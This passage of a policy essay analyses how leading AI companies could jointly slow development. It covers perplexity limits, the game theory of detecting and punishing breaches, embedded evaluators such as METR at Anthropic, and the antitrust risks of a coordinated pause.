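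Comparing companies is also difficult. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to a fixed limit than it is. OpenAI staff replied that they could easily adjust for this, which seems right. But the companies would have to agree on the adjustment before they knew which of them it would hurt.

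How much a perplexity limit would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that it does. Even halving the speed might be too much for a coalition facing a determined holdout. At 52 percent of full speed, the coalition would take about 23 months to reach a capability that is otherwise one year away, while a holdout six months behind and moving at full speed would reach it in 18.

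Lifting a limit could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, observes that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place. Once the limit rose or the agreement collapsed, they could use all of them at once. He prefers limits on computing power or delays before deployment. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the danger, since each step would release only part of the accumulated progress.

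Kaplan proposes tracking three things in addition to perplexity: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The third is the most relevant to a speed limit. For example, companies could agree to wait 14 days before using a new model in research, 30 days once AI had doubled their research speed, and 60 days once AI had quadrupled it. METR recently found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so the 30-day wait would already be close to taking effect.

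Such a schedule should also limit how far a refusal can set it back. If Google declined to go from 30 days to 60, the others could stay at 30 instead of returning to none, and try again on a fixed date a few months later. In the ten-step example, a developer that stops after a breach keeps whatever it gained from the completed steps. Each completed step of an AI agreement should likewise remain in force unless keeping it would mean the signatories were overtaken.

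## Detecting breaches, answering them and staying within antitrust law

A commitment that grows in steps works only if companies notice when one of them misses a step. Many of the steps proposed for AI are hard to see from outside. Anthropic's model releases are public, but its rivals can't tell whether it waited 14 days before using a model in its own research.

### How quickly the others must notice

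Companies that expect to compete for years can punish a breach later, and this prospect may keep them honest without a court. Suppose a company that cheats gains *g* a month until the others notice, which takes *d* months. From then on it loses *l* a month, because the others penalise it or drop their own restraint. The discount factor δ is the weight the company gives to next month compared with this one. In today's terms, cheating brings in *g*(1 − δᵈ)/(1 − δ) and later loses *l*δᵈ/(1 − δ). The company does better to keep its word if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

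δᵈ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

If the gain and the loss are equal and δ is 0.9, 0.9ᵈ must be at least one half. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the others must notice within six months. The table gives the limit in whole months for other values.

| Weight on next month (δ) | Loss is half the gain | Loss equals the gain | Loss is twice the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
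| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A weight of 0.9 can be realistic even for a large company, which would normally value next month's profit at about 99 percent of this month's. The weight falls to about 0.9 if there is also a 9 percent chance each month that somebody wins the race or the agreement ends for another reason. That chance rises as the race nears its end, so inspections have to become faster.

Inspectors don't have to find every breach. If they visit monthly, a one in nine chance of catching a cheat at each visit is enough to deter cheating when gain and loss are equal and δ is 0.9. On average they take nine months to catch a cheat, longer than the six allowed above, but the cheat also risks being caught in the first month, when it has gained little.

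The formula assumes that the others can still hurt the cheat once they find out. Suppose two companies agree to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed. It gains half a month on the other every month, so after six months it is three months ahead, about as much as the shortest estimate of the American lead over open-weight models. If that is enough to win the race, the cheat never suffers the later loss. Cheating on a restraint on the most advanced work therefore probably has to be detected within weeks.

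Poor information also causes undeserved punishments. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a cartel whose members see only the market price, which can fall because demand is weak or because somebody is cheating. They showed that such a cartel must sometimes start a price war even when everyone has complied, because otherwise the threat of a price war would not deter cheating.

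### Why a threat to punish may be empty

Folk theorems show that patient parties can keep cooperating in a group of any size, as long as each believes that its own breach would bring punishment. The economist Mancur Olson argued that only small groups can sustain cooperation. Barrett reconciles the two by requiring agreements to be renegotiation-proof, which means that after a breach, the other parties must prefer punishing the cheat to forgiving it and starting again.

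In the ten-developer example, a developer that restrains itself loses 3.5, and every developer gains 1. If a member that cheats must make amends by restraining itself for a month while the others do not, each of the others gains 1.

| Members | Each gets if they forgive the cheat at once | Each gets by punishing it | Do they punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1 | No |

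A coalition of ten could threaten a cheat with this punishment, but each of the other nine members would give up 5.5 a month to impose it, so a potential cheat would not believe the threat. Only the coalition of four can make a believable threat, and even there the cheat must be patient enough to accept −2.5 for one month to return to 0.5 a month afterwards. It will do so if δ is at least five sixths.

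Four is also the largest stable coalition when the game is played only once. Barrett proves that the two limits are always equal when the cost of taking part does not depend on how many others do. At worst, a member that cheats acts as it would if it had left, so a threat that deters leaving also deters cheating. Barrett concludes that free riding limits cooperation more than poor compliance does. That seems right for treaties whose members can observe each other, but it is too optimistic for AI. Rivals can respond the same day if a company leaves openly, but a company that cheats in secret benefits from their restraint until they find out.

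A coalition can get round the limit by punishing on a smaller scale. In 2006, Geir Asheim and co-authors found that two regional climate treaties can keep more countries cooperating than one global treaty. When a country cheats, only the members of its own treaty suspend their efforts. With two groups of four developers, each punisher gets 5 while the cheat makes amends (1 from the cheat and 4 from the other group), compared with 4.5 if it forgives. Both groups can therefore make believable threats, and eight developers restrain themselves instead of four. Among a large number of countries, two small groups would still leave nearly everyone outside, according to a VoxEU column on Osmani and Tol's work. But AI has few enough leading developers for a second group to make a difference.

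Jobst Heitzig, Kai Lessmann and Yong Zou proposed a gentler punishment in 2011. A party that falls short must do more in the next period, in proportion to its shortfall, while the others do slightly less, so that the total stays on target. Suppose ten developers each owe 20 days of safety testing a month, and each day costs the tester 3.5 and gives every developer, including the tester, a benefit of 1. If one developer does only 10 days, it saves 35 in testing costs but loses 10 in benefits, for a net gain of 25. The next month it owes 29 days and the others owe 19 each, which adds up to the required 200. Its nine extra days cost 31.5, or about 28 when discounted back to the first month, which is more than it gained by cheating. The others also have no reason to forgive it, since returning to 20 days each would mean an extra day of testing for each of them with no increase in the total.

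This avoids Barrett's limit because nobody has to abandon restraint altogether to punish. But the cheat has to accept its larger obligation. Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and withdrew before the penalty could apply. The method also suits some AI commitments better than others, because a company can make up missed days of testing but can't take back a model whose weights it has published.

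### Why companies that never commit escape punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which companies can choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Two developers compete to complete a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, say 1.5, but if it wins, it has probability *p* of losing everything in an accident. Developers that finish together share the prize.

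When the prize is much larger than the profits along the way, the two developers are jointly better off taking risks if *s*(1 − *p*) is above 1. At a speed *s* of 1.5, this holds when the risk *p* is below about 33 percent. When the risk is above about 78 percent, caution is better for each developer individually as well as for the two jointly. Between those levels, both would be better off if both were careful, but each has an incentive to take risks.

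Before racing, each developer may promise to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the promise? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Committed and safe | Yes | Safe if both promise, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Safe without a promise | No | Always safe |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
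| Punisher | Yes | Safe if both promise, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |

Punishment reduces the cheat's speed, for example from 1.5 to 0.5. In one version, the careful developer imposes the punishment and loses speed too. In a second version, an outside institution such as the EU imposes it and the careful developer loses nothing. Developers copy whichever strategies earn the most, and the model's output is how common each strategy becomes.

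In both versions, only developers that promise to be safe and break that promise are punished, so open risk-takers never are. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage, because punishing every unsafe developer would also discourage risks worth taking, and regulators often can't tell in advance which risks those are. Open risk-takers become the most common type when the risk is low, and punishers do in much of the middle range of risk. Punishers defeat open risk-takers without punishing them, because they are careful only towards developers that make the same promise, so a holdout never gets to race against a careful opponent.

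That defence depends on each race having only two developers. A company with five rivals has to choose one level of safety for each model it trains, so if it lowers that level because of one holdout, the four rivals that kept their promises suffer too. Han and colleagues expect the results to carry over to larger groups but leave commitments among many developers to future work. In their model, an accident also harms only the developer that caused it. If the public bears part of the harm, a narrower range of risks is worth taking, and letting holdouts go unpunished looks much less attractive.

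The punisher strategy also needs an effective punishment, because some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat. A company that stopped sharing safety research with a cheat might hurt itself about as much as the cheat, but one that controlled the cheat's supply of chips would hurt itself less by cutting it off.

### What companies do after signing

After a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, the main American trade association required its members to follow the programme's codes on pollution and safety, but for years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

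In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and they reduced their pollution more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared similar plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. A likely explanation is that companies with something to hide gain the most from a well-known label, and they can keep it without improving if nobody inspects them. The industry association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

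For AI, the best evidence concerns the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and co-authors scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also get zero. Still, a safeguard that nobody can confirm gives a rival little reason to keep its own promise.

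### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators internal access to check its conduct. The first step of Amodei's September plan was to embed evaluators in a company with access similar to that of employees. They would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company.

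The fullest account of METR's terms is a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and it encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

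The arrangement soon revealed information that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

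That review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. The delay is within the six months the formula allows when gain and loss are equal, but it is longer than the shortest estimate of the American lead. METR was reviewing a long report and could presumably report a plain breach much sooner, but a commitment should still set a deadline for reporting one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Holdouts therefore make monitoring harder even at companies that accept it, because they can read anything an evaluator publishes. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. To check a simple commitment, such as a 14-day wait, rivals need to know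 only whether the company kept it, and an evaluator can report that without revealing any research.

A harsher objection concerns the evaluators' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and works in a research centre that also hosts some of their employees. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR does not act under a law, and Anthropic can withdraw its access whenever it likes. This is a serious weakness if the evaluators are supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something, but it matters less if they only have to inform others, because rivals would also learn something if a company suddenly expelled its evaluators. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, so companies could no longer choose whether to have them.

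Another problem is that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, although its own criteria exclude evaluators that depend on the company financially. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

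An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and co-authors arranged for a group of factories to have auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and occasionally had their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigns an evaluator to each company.

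Embedded evaluators can assess only the companies that let them in. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Altman has said that OpenAI will follow Anthropic's example. The White House accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator at six companies, including xAI, but does not require that the evaluator be embedded. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". For developers that admit no evaluators, a coalition has to rely on cruder evidence, such as the size of their data centres, tests of their released models and reports from employees.

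### When slowing down together breaks the law

Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, known outside the United States as competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

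Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products. The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate; one company's failed test still limits another's output |
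| The companies agree with each other to pause | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | Very low |

The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to prosecute. Written commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for leaving all help to prove that an agreement exists. Wide participation may also increase the legal risk, because a pause that includes every leading developer does the most for safety but leaves customers with no alternative.

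Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In 1978, an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

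Punishing a holdout can be legally riskier than agreeing to slow down. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, was illegal per se. An agreement among cloud companies to deny chips to any developer without an approved auditor would look similar. Later cases have been more lenient towards groups that lack market power or control over something their competitors need, but a boycott by such a group would put little pressure on a holdout.

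### How far companies can go without an exemption

Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption, ABC News reported. In a September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. Both can be right, because OpenAI can test its models longer, admit evaluators or pause its training without asking anyone. It can also respond when a rival does the same, because parallel conduct without an agreement is generally lawful.

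Conditional offers come closer to violating antitrust law. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had said on a call with investors that the company would stop undercutting its only large rival, but would return to the price war if that rival kept competing for its customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the companies had made no agreement. An AI company's offer to slow development if Google does has a similar form, though a very different purpose. The company could reduce the antitrust risk by addressing the offer to a government that would set the terms.

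A president's approval doesn't protect companies either. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave oil companies no immunity. The White House accord carries little risk because audits and board committees don't limit what a company sells. An agreement in the same talks to limit the pace of AI development would carry more risk.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends reducing the antitrust risk of safety cooperation through clearer guidance from regulators and laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Since 1984, for example, US law has required courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that register with the government face only single damages. The Justice Department and the FTC dropped their general guidelines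 on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants new guidelines to describe when a pause would be judged by the rule of reason. That would help, but federal guidance can't stop lawsuits by states or customers.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, they would be obeying the law instead of conspiring. A less drastic option is to let companies coordinate under official supervision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies do this, which gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

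Legal permission would also make commitments stronger. Barrett points out that when cooperation between companies is legal, they can write it into a contract and go to court over a breach. A coalition of American developers would then not need to be self-enforcing, and the limit of four would not apply to it, but this legal enforcement would not extend to Chinese developers.

### The insurers who left

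The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance shows that an antitrust threat can break up a coalition without a lawsuit. Eight large insurers founded it in 2021, with United Nations support, to cut the emissions linked to their policies to net zero by 2050. It grew to about 30 members. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that working collectively exposed it to "material antitrust risks", and Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April.

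In May 2023, 23 Republican state attorneys general warned the alliance's members in a letter that their targets might violate antitrust law. Within weeks, AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and many others had left. In July, the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, and it closed in April 2024. No court ruled on whether it had done anything illegal.

The insurers that left first may have had other reasons, since several did a lot of business in Republican states. But an AI coalition would face the same pressure, and it would be asking for more than emissions targets. President Trump has already called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy. Members should get legal advice and, if possible, government approval before they sign, because a company that discovers the legal risk afterwards can start a chain of exits like the one that destroyed the insurers' alliance.

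### The case for keeping competition law strict

Companies have often claimed, as the engineers did, that limiting competition benefits the public. A shared slowdown would let the leading AI developers earn money from their existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Customers would struggle to tell whether a two-month delay had made the next model safer or had only made the current one more profitable. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general from both parties have urged Congress to pass AI safety laws that don't shield the leading companies from competition.

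Cooperation can reduce safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had held technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. AI developers that meet to agree on a reasonable amount of testing could likewise end up agreeing not to do more.

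These dangers are a good reason to refuse AI companies a general antitrust exemption. Felstead, who wants to make safety cooperation easier, also opposes one. A narrow exemption could cover incident reports, shared tests and minimum safeguards, but exclude discussion of prices, customers or release plans. It could require the companies to publish their agreements, admit smaller rivals on equal terms and apply for renewal every year or two. Each company would remain free to be more careful than the others.

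A slowdown is harder to fit into such an exemption, because it limits how far companies may develop their AI, and the companies would gain commercially from setting that limit themselves. It would be safer for a government to set the limit after hearing from customers and smaller developers, and for the evaluators to report directly to that government. The companies would lose some control over the terms but would have a much better defense against a charge of running a cartel.
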